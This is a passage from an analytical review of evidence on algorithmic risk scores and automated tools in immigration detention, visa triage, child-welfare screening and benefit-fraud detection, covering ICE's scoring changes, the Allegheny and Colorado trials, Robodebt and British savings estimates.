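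Germany may soon automate more of the process. The interior ministry's draft law, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (Bundesministerium des Innern, 2026), would add rules on automated monitoring of asylum procedures and automated checks against public internet data.

### The American detention score

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used its Risk Classification Assessment since 2012 to recommend whether to detain people it arrests. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) published the scoring rules. The software scores danger to the public, mostly from criminal history, and separately scores flight risk, subtracting points for family and other ties. Under the original rules, someone who lived with close family (−1), had been at the same address for six months (−1), had an American child (−2) and had a lawyer (−1)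 scored −5, just low enough to be rated a low flight risk. The software recommended release only if both risks were low. A supervisor made the final decision and had to explain any departure from the recommendation.

ICE then changed the rules several times.

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Drug possession counts as a moderate offence, and the limit for low danger falls from 4 points to 3 | One recent possession conviction rules out a release recommendation |
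| February 2015 | Unauthorized entry after 1 January 2014 adds 14 flight points, with 9 enough for high risk | Date of arrival outweighs most signs of whether someone will flee |
| June 2017 | ICE removes the release recommendation | The software can only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor |

Although some changes were harsher, the 2014 rules also recommended release for more people with family ties and no criminal record. But ICE told its offices that the changes were meant to match its priorities and the decisions staff were already making, and that it expected fewer overrides. Evans and Koulish asked for the data behind the risk factors but received no document showing where the factors came from.

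Supervisors were overriding a quarter of the ICE risk assessment tool's recommendations in February 2013. Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* puts the rate at nearly 22% for the first year and 7.6% after the 2014 changes. Because ICE had rewritten the tool to agree with its staff, the drop is very weak evidence that staff came to trust the tool or that its recommendations improved.

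Officers objected more often to lenient ratings than to harsh ones. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, analysed 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016. Under an early version of the software, officers objected in 33% of low-danger cases and 18% of high-danger cases. Under the version in use before the 2016 election, the figures were 20% and 2%. Politics seems to have influenced the objections. The officers' union endorsed Donald Trump on Monday 26 September 2016. Officers objected to 26% of low-danger ratings over a 44-day period around that date, but to 44% on the Tuesday and 53% on the Wednesday after the endorsement. The software had not changed that week, although the mix of cases may have.

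The 2017 change allowed a much better test. In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) used a regression discontinuity to compare decisions just before and just after 5 June 2017. Releases, including those on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Officers kept following the tool almost as often as before, even though it now recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. Supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who chose release.

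This design is valid if nothing else that affected releases changed abruptly on the same date. A longer before-and-after comparison would be much less reliable. In a court filing, the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020) reported the share of people ICE detained among those the software rated low on both risks. That share rose from 58% in 2016 to 97% in 2018, but it had already jumped from 35% to 76% between 2014 and 2015. The definition of low risk also changed in 2015, so the yearly figures don't cover comparable groups.

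Hausman's study shows that the software strongly influenced decisions and that human review did little to counteract the change. The study measured whether people were released, not whether they fled or committed crimes, so it can't show whether the extra detention prevented either. Hausman also couldn't separate the effect of removing the release recommendation from the effect of ICE's changes to the flight scores.

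Official audits concentrated on procedure. The Department of Homeland Security inspector general's *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (2015) called ICE's risk score time-consuming and "not effective in determining which aliens to release." A 2024 report from the same office found that ICE had not run the assessment for 33% of detained people, according to HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*. HSToday also reported that over two years ICE released 3% of the 339,478 people the software recommended detaining, and that 190 of 266 sampled files lacked a sufficient justification. An audit that requires ICE to justify departing from the score doesn't establish that the score was right.

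### Canada's faster visa decisions

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, began using software in 2018 to sort visitor visa applications from China into routine and complex files. It later added applications from India, and in January 2022 it extended the system to all visitor visa applications from abroad (IRCC, 2022). The software can determine that a routine applicant meets the eligibility rules, but only an officer can refuse an application.

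IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) claims that staff can assess non-complex files for eligibility 87% faster with the system. This figure covers one step of the process, for the easiest files, and it depends heavily on the comparison group. Suppose routine files used to take 6 minutes and complex ones 20, in equal numbers, for an average of 13. If the software cuts routine files to 3 minutes, they are 50% quicker than before, but 77% quicker than the old average for all files.

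The National Research Council of Canada, another government body, reviewed the system in 2018, but its review addressed a different question. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026) notes that the review doesn't cover everything in the federal directive on automated decisions, which took effect in 2019.

Faster processing does not show that the decisions are correct. The ban on automated refusals is a safeguard, but sorting could still influence refusals if officers look harder for problems in files marked complex. IRCC could test this by hiding the label from officers on a random sample of files. It could also send some routine files through ordinary review and count how many officers refuse.

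### Why migration authorities rarely run trials

Secrecy is one obstacle to trials. Evans and Koulish's effort to obtain the American scoring rules took more than six years, and the department at first replied that it had no relevant records. ICE also keeps the score from detainees and from the immigration judges who review detention, so a challenge in court is unlikely to expose a scoring error. An authority has little reason to pay for a trial when so few people can force it to defend its tool.

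Authorities also disagree about what a good outcome is. Canada's headline figure measures time saved, ICE's score is supposed to help prevent flight and crime, and an asylum office should protect people who would be in danger at home. Two ministries could accept the same trial results and still disagree about whether a tool that increased refusals had succeeded.

### The missing outcomes of refused people

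The hardest obstacle is that officials never learn what would have happened to most of the people they turn away. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) uses bail to explain the problem. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail can't find out whether that person would have come to court. Researchers call such data selectively labelled because the outcome is recorded only for people who received a particular decision.

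Suppose a visa office receives 1,000 applications, admits 700 people and refuses 300. Of those admitted, 35 overstay, or 5%. The share of all applicants who would overstay if admitted is

P(Y) = P(Y | admitted) × 0.7 + P(Y | refused) × 0.3

where Y means that a person would overstay. The office knows that P(Y | admitted) is 0.05, but it has no data on P(Y | refused), which could be anything from 0 to 1. The overall rate could therefore be anywhere from 3.5% to 33.5%. If all 300 would have overstayed, every refusal was correct by this standard. If none would have, every refusal was a mistake.

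A stricter tool is easier to test than a more lenient one because the office can't observe whether the people it refused would have overstayed. If a score would have rejected 50 of the 700 people admitted, the office can check how many of those 50 overstayed. It can't do this for 50 of the 300 people refused whom a score would have admitted.

Analysts can estimate the missing outcomes by assuming that refused people would have behaved like admitted people with similar files. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact estimates under an assumption of this kind, provided that every type of applicant has some chance of being admitted. But if officers refused people for reasons missing from the file, such as an evasive answer, the method generally gives a range instead of a single figure.

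Comparing strict and lenient officers can also show how some refused applicants would have behaved. Suppose two officers each receive 1,000 similar applications at random. The strict one admits 700 people, of whom 35 overstay, and the lenient one admits 900, of whom 65 overstay. If the lenient officer would admit everyone the strict one would, the extra 200 people account for 30 overstays, a rate of 15%. The strict officer would have refused all 200, although 85% of them would not have overstayed. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) traces this approach from studies of bail to a 2022 study of immigration detention. The approach gives no information about the 100 people the lenient officer refused.

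As the American score became harsher, it also became more difficult to test. Only about 5% of decisions after June 2017 ended in release, so there were few released people whose behaviour could show whether a low score meant a low risk.

ICE also failed to track outcomes it could have observed. In its supervised release programme, the share of people leaving who had absconded fell from 10.8% in 2010 to 4.9% in 2012. But in 2011 the agency began ending supervision early for many participants, and it counted absconding only while they were in the programme. The number of people leaving doubled, from 8,591 to 17,524, while the number who absconded fell only from 927 to 851. Much of the fall in the rate may therefore have come from including more people who left early and no longer tracking them.

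### A feasible trial for an asylum office

An asylum office could randomly assign similar cases to officers who see a tool's report and officers who don't, and then track the appeals. Nobody would lose a hearing or an appeal because of the trial. The office should count overturned refusals per 1,000 cases assigned, not per refusal, because the tool may change how many people officers refuse. If officers without the report had 42 refusals overturned per 1,000 cases and those with it had 30, the trial would need about 3,800 cases in each group to detect the difference with 80% power. It would need more cases if each officer handled many of them, since one unusually strict officer could affect hundreds of results.

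Appeals are an imperfect measure of whether decisions are correct. People with lawyers appeal more often and probably win more often, so the office should offer the same legal help to both groups. Applicants also don't appeal when an officer wrongly accepts them, so a tool that just made officers more generous would look good on this measure. A separate panel could re-decide a random sample of both approvals and refusals without seeing the tool's report or the original decision.

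The trial should also run for at least a year, because staff may change how they use a tool as they get used to it. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, studied a large Texas county that introduced bail risk scores overnight. Pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but the effect lasted no more than two months.

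## Risk scores in child protection

Some American child welfare agencies, unlike asylum offices, have run trials that randomly assign whether staff see a tool's score for a case. Agencies receive about four million calls a year about possible abuse or neglect, and they can't visit every family. A missed case can end in a child's death, and an unnecessary investigation can traumatize a family. The best-known tool for deciding which cases to investigate is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county around Pittsburgh has used since 2016. Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology led its development and later built similar tools for two Colorado counties. The strongest evidence comes from a trial in one of those counties.

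### From a phone call to a score

Someone, often a teacher, doctor or police officer with a legal duty to report suspicions, phones a hotline, and a worker records the allegation. The software looks up earlier records on the household and estimates each child's probability of removal to foster care within two years:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)))

Each x is a fact from the records, such as the number of earlier reports about the family, and each b is the weight the model gives that fact. The term b₀ sets the starting level. In an invented example, if the sum in the inner brackets is −4, the probability is 1.8%. If two further facts add 1.8 to the sum, the probability rises to 10%. With hundreds of facts to choose from, some will correlate with past removals by chance, so the developers use a method called LASSO, which penalizes large weights and sets many weights to zero.

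The software then sorts the probabilities into 20 bands. Grimon and Mills (2026) report in *Better Together?* that in the Colorado county they studied, a score of 1 meant a less than 0.5% chance of removal, a score of 15 meant 14%, and a score of 20 meant 48%. The screen shows the highest score among the household's children most prominently.

The Colorado model doesn't use the new allegation, so staff always have important information that isn't reflected in the score. A child with no history may get a low score even when the caller describes sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. Another child may score 19 because of old reports, although the new one doesn't describe anything that counts as abuse or neglect.

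Allegheny's tool estimates the chance that a judge will order a child's removal within two years of the report, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). Its first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again, and showed the higher of the two scores. If the removal score was above 18, the default was to investigate, but staff could decide otherwise.

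### What an AUC of 0.76 means

Developers usually summarize a model's accuracy by its AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the probability that a randomly chosen child whom the agency later removed from home received a higher score than a randomly chosen child whom it did not. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. The Colorado model scored 0.76, which means it ranked such pairs correctly about three times in four, and Allegheny's scored 0.72.

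A good AUC doesn't mean that most high scores are correct. Even among Colorado children with a score of 20, slightly more than half would not be removed from home within two years. A good AUC also doesn't show that an investigation would help the children who score highest.

The model predicts whether a child will be removed from home, which is an imperfect measure of harm. The developers chose removal because it is one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's own records, but it is a decision by officials. If nobody discovers that a child is being beaten, the child appears safe in those records. And if an agency removed more children from some families because it watched them more closely, the model will give similar families higher risk scores.

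The developers tested this proxy against hospital records in Pittsburgh. AUT's *Algorithm sensitive to child injury risk* (2020) reports that children with high Allegheny scores were nine times as likely as those with low scores to go to hospital with an abusive injury, and says this settles the debate about the proxy. The finding is good evidence that the score contains information about real harm, and Grimon and Mills later found a similar pattern in Colorado. It doesn't settle the debate, though, because a ninefold risk can still be small. If one in 1,000 low scorers had such an injury, only nine in 1,000 high scorers would.

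The university also says that the tool is particularly sensitive to the risk facing white children, and infers that agencies may be under-protecting them. The finding could also mean that the score predicts injury less well among Black children.

### Allegheny's claims and the outside evaluation

Allegheny County wanted its Family Screening Tool to make screening decisions more accurate and consistent. The county also commissioned an outside evaluation before the launch, which few deployers do. Stanford University won the contract in early 2016 through open competition, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). The evaluators had not built the tool, but the county paid them and supplied the data.

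Allegheny County said in a 2019 press release, *Impact Evaluation on Allegheny Family Screening Tool Released*, that the tool and accompanying policy changes had improved accuracy and reduced racial disparities. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) were more cautious in the evaluation itself, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*. They compared about 31,000 children reported in the 19 months before August 2016 with about 34,000 reported in the 18 months from December 2016. They examined only reports that staff could choose whether to investigate, which made up 79% of all reports in 2017.

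| Measure, before → after | All children | White children | Black children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigated children who then had further action or a new report within 60 days | 42.9% → 46.6% | 39.3% → 46.4% | 47.3% → 47.5% |
| Children not investigated who had no new report within 60 days | 85.0% → 84.3% | 84.1% → 83.8% | 84.4% → 83.0% |
| Share of children investigated | 48.2% → 46.2% | 43.7% → 42.9% | 53.1% → 50.3% |

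The first row is the main evidence for better accuracy. After adjusting for the mix of cases, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince estimate that staff correctly chose about 24 more children a month for investigation, almost all of them white. This measure doesn't show that fewer children were hurt, and it depends partly on the agency's own decisions, since "further action" means that the agency opened or continued a case.

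The claim about racial disparities is true of the first row, where the gap shrank from eight points to one because the figure for white children rose. The gap in investigation rates also narrowed, from 9.4 points to 7.4. But Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that the investigation rate for Black children had already been falling, and that the fall largely stopped after the tool was introduced. If the rate would have kept falling without the tool, the tool may have led to more investigations of Black children. The evaluators found no large or consistent differences between racial groups, and described the tool as having "a modest positive effect on some screening outcomes."

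Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince used an interrupted time series, with no other county as a comparison. This method extends the earlier trend and checks whether the figures jump when the tool is introduced. Accuracy rose by ten percentage points, then fell by about half a point a month. It had been about 54% in August 2013, so the initial rise reversed only part of an earlier decline. At about the same time, the county made other changes, including lowering the age below which a child's household automatically got a preliminary home visit and giving call screeners a larger role in the decision. The evaluation can't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the score.

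The evaluation found no significant improvement in consistency, the county's other aim, but it compared only 11 call screeners and could easily have missed a gain. It also assessed a version of the tool that the county had replaced in December 2018 (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019), five months before the press release.

The same evaluators reported again four years later. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2023) credits the tool and surrounding policy changes with fewer removals and smaller racial differences. Its comparison group is more serious allegations, which the county must investigate whatever the score. Removals fell in that group too, but by a smaller amount that was not statistically significant. As with the two patrol maps in Los Angeles, the lack of significance in one group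 doesn't show that the two changes differ.

### Whether workers or the score reduced the racial gap

A second group of researchers, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), credited the workers with reducing racial disparities. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, they compared the decisions of Allegheny's staff with a rule of investigating every child whom the tool rated as high risk. Under that rule, the county would have investigated 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Staff who could see the score investigated 50.2% of Black children and 43.1% of white children, a gap of 7.1 points.

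Part of the difference arises because the county would have investigated more children overall under the rule, 58% rather than about 47%. But the conclusion also holds under a stricter rule. If the county had investigated only the children in the tool's "mandatory" band, about a quarter of the total, the gap would still have been 11.7 points.

Grimon and Mills cite a study, co-written by the tool's developers, which found that the tool reduced racial disparities. This is consistent with the findings of Stapleton and colleagues, because the developers compared decisions made with and without the tool, while Stapleton's team compared staff who had the tool with the tool on its own. Workers using the tool may have produced a smaller racial gap than either workers or the tool would have alone. In Stapleton's figures, the improvement over workers alone looks small at best, with a gap of 7.8 points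 before the tool and 7.1 after it.

The county's control of the data also affected this debate. After Stapleton and colleagues had written up their first results, the county told them that it used a different dataset internally and that one of the variables they had used contained errors. In the first dataset, the score alone was correct for 51.0% of children and staff were correct for 46.5%. In the new one, the score was correct for 48.4% and staff for 50.4%. An apparent ten-point rise in investigations also disappeared. The researchers published both sets of results and withdrew their claim that the score was more accurate. Their finding about the racial gap held in both datasets.

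### The Colorado trial

Grimon and Mills tested the score in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022. Small teams of social workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports and decide which families to investigate. A computer randomly assigned each household, identified by the mother, to one of two groups. The team could look up the score for households in one group, while the same screen showed no score for those in the other. A family kept its assignment if somebody reported it again, so the researchers could follow children over time.

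The analysis covers 4,681 children. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the decisions where they could see it. They investigated about 30% of children in both groups, so any benefit had to come from choosing different children to investigate or from handling cases differently.

The outcome data came from hospitals across the state, which had no part in the decisions. Grimon and Mills counted six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect, starting 30 days after the report, and averaged them with equal weight into a harm index. The index is measured in standard deviations, a measure of how much children typically differ.

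| Outcome | Control group | Change with score | p-value | Planned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index | 0 | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 | No |
| Injury visits per child | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 | Yes |
| High-priority visits per child | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 | Yes |
| Avoidable emergency visits per child | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 | Yes |
| Visits linked to drugs or alcohol per child | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 | Yes |
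| Assault or self-harm visits per child | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 | Yes |
| Visits with a maltreatment diagnosis per child | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 | Yes |
| Children in the worst 1% of the index | 1.5% | −60% | 0.004 | No |

These results are encouraging but uncertain. The 95% interval for the 21% fall in injuries runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%, and none of the six planned outcomes is statistically significant on its own. All six fell, but one hospital visit can count towards several of them, so the six results are not independent.

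Only the combined index is statistically significant at the usual threshold, and the researchers had not specified in advance how they would combine the outcomes. They acknowledge this and try other methods, which give p-values between 0.045 and 0.100. The effect has the same direction under each method, but is not always statistically significant. Like the Swiss refugee trial, this one had only about an even chance of detecting an effect of the size it found.

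The smallest p-value in the table depends on only about 47 children, the worst 1%, with roughly 31 in the control group and 16 in the other. Grimon and Mills use this result to estimate that the tool spared about 20 children from maltreatment and saved the public $1.25 million, against costs of about $280,000 over two years. The tool would pay for itself even if it spared only five children, but the estimate is based on an outcome that nobody had planned to test.

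### Errors in the randomization

Vaithianathan's research group, the Centre for Social Data Analytics, ran the randomization and made two mistakes. In the first months, its software overwrote some assignments, and Grimon and Mills dropped the 238 affected children. The group's attempted fix assigned siblings separately if the records listed no mother, and gave the whole family the score if any sibling was assigned to receive it. Three such siblings had a one in eight chance of being in the control group, instead of one in two.

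Grimon and Mills correct for this by comparing children from sibling groups of the same size, which is sound. The repair also moved 80 children from the control group to the group with scores partway through the trial. Under the least favourable assumption about those children, the p-value for the harm index rises to 0.10.

The analysis leaves out nearly a third of the children in the original draw. Most of these exclusions look harmless, because they depend on facts settled before the team discussed the case, such as whether a sibling was already in the trial. The children remaining in the two groups were also similar in age, score and earlier hospital visits.

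The results have also changed between drafts. A version from February 2025 reported a 29% fall in injuries. An early draft also reported that the tool made workers less likely to investigate children with high scores, but that result disappeared when the researchers removed 544 children whose cases had gone to overflow meetings where nobody looked at the tool. They also corrected a statistical test that had made the reduction in health gaps between groups look highly significant. It is good practice to disclose such corrections, but the changes are a reason to wait for a second trial before relying on the exact figures.

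Grimon and Mills's trial is more independent than the Swiss one, because they didn't build the tool and a Princeton University centre funded their work. But the developers controlled the randomization, and the study is part of a wider research programme that Vaithianathan helps to lead.

The trial supports only weak conclusions about race, because just 170 of the children were Black. Among children with below-median scores, workers without the tool were about 43 percentage points more likely in the regression to investigate a Black child than another child. With the tool, the gap almost disappeared. However, the smallest group in this comparison contains only 23 children, and the records don't give a race for 29% of the sample. The reduction in the gap is not significant in the preregistered version of the test.

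### Better decisions without following the score

In both groups, workers were about as likely to investigate a child with a high score as a child with a low one. Yet workers with the tool seem to have chosen better. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without the tool. The children whom teams decided not to investigate also had somewhat fewer worrying hospital visits afterwards when the teams had the tool.

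Grimon and Mills favour the explanation that the score summarized a family's history, which left the team more time to think about the new allegation. The discussion notes offer some support. Teams with the score more often mentioned siblings and custody, and more often distinguished past events from present ones, although both increases were only about four percentage points. The benefits were also concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. But any prompt to think about family history might have had the same effect. A trial could test this by giving some teams a written checklist instead of the score.

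The size of the effect is hard to explain just by better choices about whom to investigate. Suppose the tool led workers to investigate an extra 5% of children and skip a different 5%, who came to no harm. To lower the average by 0.05 standard deviations, each newly investigated child would have to improve by one standard deviation. Children whom the agency removed to foster care during the trial were only 0.46 standard deviations worse off than the rest. A few children account for much of the harm, so such a large benefit is possible, but it is a lot to expect from one investigation.

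Grimon and Mills also ask whether the score would have done better alone. The law ruled out testing this directly, so they considered a hypothetical rule that investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They generously assumed that children whom workers had investigated but the rule would have skipped would have been no worse off without an investigation. For children whom only the rule would have investigated, they tried a range of possible benefits. Workers with the score still did slightly better under most realistic assumptions, but the difference was not significant, so the paper's claim that people and software together outperformed either alone is too strong with respect to software alone. The rule would also have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families than workers did.

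### Other trials of the same idea

Maria Fitzpatrick and colleagues ran an earlier trial of another of Vaithianathan's tools in Douglas County, Colorado. They randomized by team and day, so a family could change groups if it was reported again. The trial found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates. According to Grimon and Mills, the randomization design and disruption from COVID-19 left the trial with too little power to detect effects on children. It is therefore not evidence against the injury result in the larger county.

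In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), none of whom had helped to build the tool, analysed transcripts of recorded team discussions about 207 reports in Douglas County. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly ignored those in between. When a score disagreed with their own view, they tended to say that it put too much weight on old history. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision, although teams could see a score for only some of the 207 reports. Staff in job centres also often disregard scores.

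As in the larger trial, workers in the transcripts rarely deferred to the score. But if scores changed as few decisions in the larger trial as they visibly did in Douglas County, a 21% fall in injuries would be very hard to explain. The score may have influenced discussions in ways that a transcript doesn't reveal, or the true effect may be smaller than the estimate.

In a third trial, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) randomized 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. The results suggest a different mechanism. Supervisors who saw the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, while decisions about lower-risk children changed little. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no sign that racial disparities widened.

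This is a second randomized result in favour of giving staff a score, but it doesn't replicate the first. The score led to more intervention for the children it rated highest in Northampton but not in Colorado, where repeat reports did not fall significantly. Fewer reports are also weaker evidence than fewer hospital visits, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a neighbour or teacher might report.

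### Tools that failed a check on their predictions

Rapid Safety Feedback is meant to identify the most dangerous cases among families already under an agency's supervision. The Florida non-profit Eckerd Kids developed it, according to CAI's *Predictive analytics in child welfare*. Illinois adopted the tool but dropped it in 2017. It had rated large numbers of children as almost certain to die or be seriously injured, yet the state's child welfare director said it was not predicting the worst cases. Deaths are so rare, even among these families, that a tool can issue many alarms and still miss most deaths. The director's judgement did not come from a controlled study, but an agency has little reason to exaggerate the failures of a tool it paid for.

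In England, the research centre What Works for Children's Social Care built models with several local authorities to predict which children's cases would become more serious. It set a minimum standard of accuracy before testing them. In the results, published in 2020, none of the models met the standard, and they missed most of the children whose cases later worsened. The researchers tested the models on past records, so no family faced an investigation because of a wrong prediction.

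## Benefit fraud, debt recovery, identity checks and job-seeker scores

Welfare offices use software to find overpaid benefits, check people's identities and advise the staff who help jobseekers. They usually report the results as money saved. Savings are harder to check than an outcome such as a child's hospital visit, because the office itself has to estimate what it would otherwise have paid.

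### How offices calculate savings

The simplest claims multiply the number of flagged cases by the money at stake in each and by the time the wrong payments would have lasted. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) also counts past overpayments, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a report by the body that audits government spending for Parliament. As a formula, its method looks roughly like this:

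S = N × h × (rD + mT)

N is the number of claims staff review, and h is the hit rate, the share in which they find an overpayment. D is the average amount already overpaid, and r is the share of it the office expects to recover. m is the monthly overpayment, and T is the number of additional months the office assumes it would have continued.

Suppose staff review 10,000 claims and find overpayments in 20% of them. The average past overpayment is £1,000, and the average monthly overpayment is £150. The office expects to recover 60% of past overpayments.

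| Assumed months (T) | Saving per incorrect claim | Total claimed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | £1,500 | £3.0 million |
| 12 | £2,400 | £4.8 million |
| 18 | £3,300 | £6.6 million |

The claimed saving more than doubles between the first row and the last, although staff found the same errors. Nobody can observe T for these claims, because the review ended the overpayment. An office could estimate it by leaving a random group of claims unreviewed for a while and measuring how long the errors last. Some claimants would report the change themselves, and other checks would catch some of the remaining errors.

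The formula also leaves out several costs. At £150 a review, staff time in this example would cost £1.5 million, half the saving in the first row. Wrongful demands stay in the total unless somebody corrects the record. If a quarter of the 2,000 findings were mistaken, the 12-month figure would include £1.2 million that nobody owed. The office would also have to pay staff to hear the appeals.

The claimed saving can increase when people lose a benefit they are entitled to. DWP's method allows for indirect effects, such as the reduced spending when a claimant closes a claim after a check begins. Some of those claimants were presumably committing fraud, but others may have been ill or unable to find the right documents.

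A savings target also gives staff no reason to look for people who receive too little. According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), DWP estimates that British claimants missed out on £3.7 billion in 2025–26 because of their own mistakes, such as not reporting a change that would have raised their benefit.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. It compared tax records with the earnings that people had reported to the welfare office, and it used no machine learning. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records often covered a whole year, so the scheme averaged the recorded earnings across fortnights.

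Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the financial year, for a total of A$26,000. She then loses her job, claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports no earnings. Averaging spreads her pay over all 26 fortnights and assigns her A$1,000 for each.

Suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, the first A$200 of earnings doesn't affect it, and every further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. Someone earning A$1,000 a fortnight would be entitled to 600 − 0.5 × 800, or A$200. Although this woman owes nothing, the software would calculate that the office had overpaid her by A$400 in each of the 13 fortnights, for a total debt of A$5,200.

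Averaging works for people with steady pay, but many people on benefits move in and out of work. Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. If a man on the same benefit earns nothing one fortnight and A$400 the next, and doesn't report the A$400, the office overpays him by A$100. His average is A$200, which is too low to reduce the benefit, so the software would find no debt.

In its 2015–16 budget, the Australian government expected a package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. The scheme went on to raise A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or about A$4,300 each, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The value of the debts almost matched the expected savings, but raising a debt doesn't save money unless it is paid, and Australia later had to refund what people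 had paid.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, found that the scheme's method of income averaging did not produce accurate results. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Australian Prime Minister Albanese quoted the commission's conclusion that Robodebt was "a costly failure of public administration, in both human and economic terms."

The scheme pursued supposed overpayments as far back as 2010–11, so people could need payslips from five or more years earlier to disprove a debt. Savings claims don't count the time they spent on this either. The department could have discovered the fault before the launch by comparing the averaged debt with the real one in only a few hundred old cases with complete payslips.

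Michigan made a similar mistake with unemployment benefits. Between 2013 and 2015, its MiDAS software treated discrepancies in the records as fraud, often without any employee examining the case, and the state demanded heavy penalties on top of repayment. Michigan later reviewed the fraud findings and reversed the great majority of those the software had made alone. It also reversed many that involved staff, so human involvement was not enough to prevent false accusations.

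### Fraud scores in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

A fraud score ranks people by how likely an investigation is to find something wrong. It doesn't calculate a debt, so a bad score mainly wastes investigators' time and puts innocent people through an investigation.

Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes how investigative journalists examined one such model. They contacted dozens of cities, but only Rotterdam was willing to share its code. It later handed over the model itself when it faced possible court action. The consulting firm Accenture had helped build the model, which the city used from 2017 to 2021 to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients. In an average year, the city investigated the 1,000 or so with the highest scores.

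The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, sex, language skills, the length of their last relationship, whether they played sports and how good a caseworker thought they were at influencing others. Because the journalists could run the model, they could see how each piece of information changed a score. They found that it discriminated by ethnicity, age, gender and parenthood, and experts judged it little better than picking people at random.

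As an illustration of "little better than random", if an investigation would find an error in 10% of all recipients' cases, investigating 1,000 recipients at random would find 100 errors. Using a model that was 20% better to choose them would find 120. The city would find 20 more errors but still investigate 880 people who had done nothing wrong. The journalists tested the model but not the investigations that followed, so they could not measure the actual gain.

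Lighthouse Reports also found that consulting firms, which often sell these systems, estimate welfare fraud at close to 5% of benefit spending, while some national audit offices estimate it at between 0.2% and 0.4%. For a city that pays €500 million in benefits, the first estimate implies about €25 million of fraud and the second €1–2 million. Part of the gap may come from how each side separates fraud from honest mistakes. But a buyer who relies on the higher estimate could expect to save more than the city actually loses to fraud.

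Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model, called Smart Check, to choose which welfare applications needed further investigation. The city consulted outside experts and benefit recipients, tested the model for bias and adjusted the training data to reduce the bias it found. In a pilot on real applications, Smart Check was no better than city staff at identifying problem applications, and it showed biases that had not appeared in the earlier tests. Amsterdam dropped the model and published the results.

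The pilot was worth its cost, because tests on past records had made the model look ready. Amsterdam's account is more credible than most deployers' reports, because the city had spent years on the tool and had good reason to want it to succeed. Nobody knows how many other cities have dropped a tool without publishing the results.

### Britain's claims and its auditor's comments

DWP's tools are harder to judge because they have had no public failure like Robodebt and no published trial of their effect on total overpayments. DWP does publish many figures, which the National Audit Office examines. DWP reported that its counter-fraud work saved £1.35 billion in 2023–24 and £2.0 billion in 2024–25, beating its target both times.

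Some of that growth came from a change in how the department estimates savings. In 2023–24 it revised its assumptions about how much of each overpayment it would recover, how long the error would have lasted and how much its checks achieved indirectly. The auditors note that this increased the savings counted for each overpayment detected from 2024–25 onwards.

The effect may be visible in Targeted Case Review, DWP's largest programme. Its agents ask people on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for evidence about their claims. The last column of the table shows the estimated savings per incorrect claim.

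| Year | Claims reviewed | Expected hit rate | Actual hit rate | Estimated savings | Savings per incorrect claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 (from August) | 25,000 | 34% | 32% | £14 million | about £1,750 |
| 2023–24 | 202,000 | 25% | 24% | £89 million | about £1,840 |
| 2024–25 | 924,000 | 24% | 20% | £478 million | about £2,590 |

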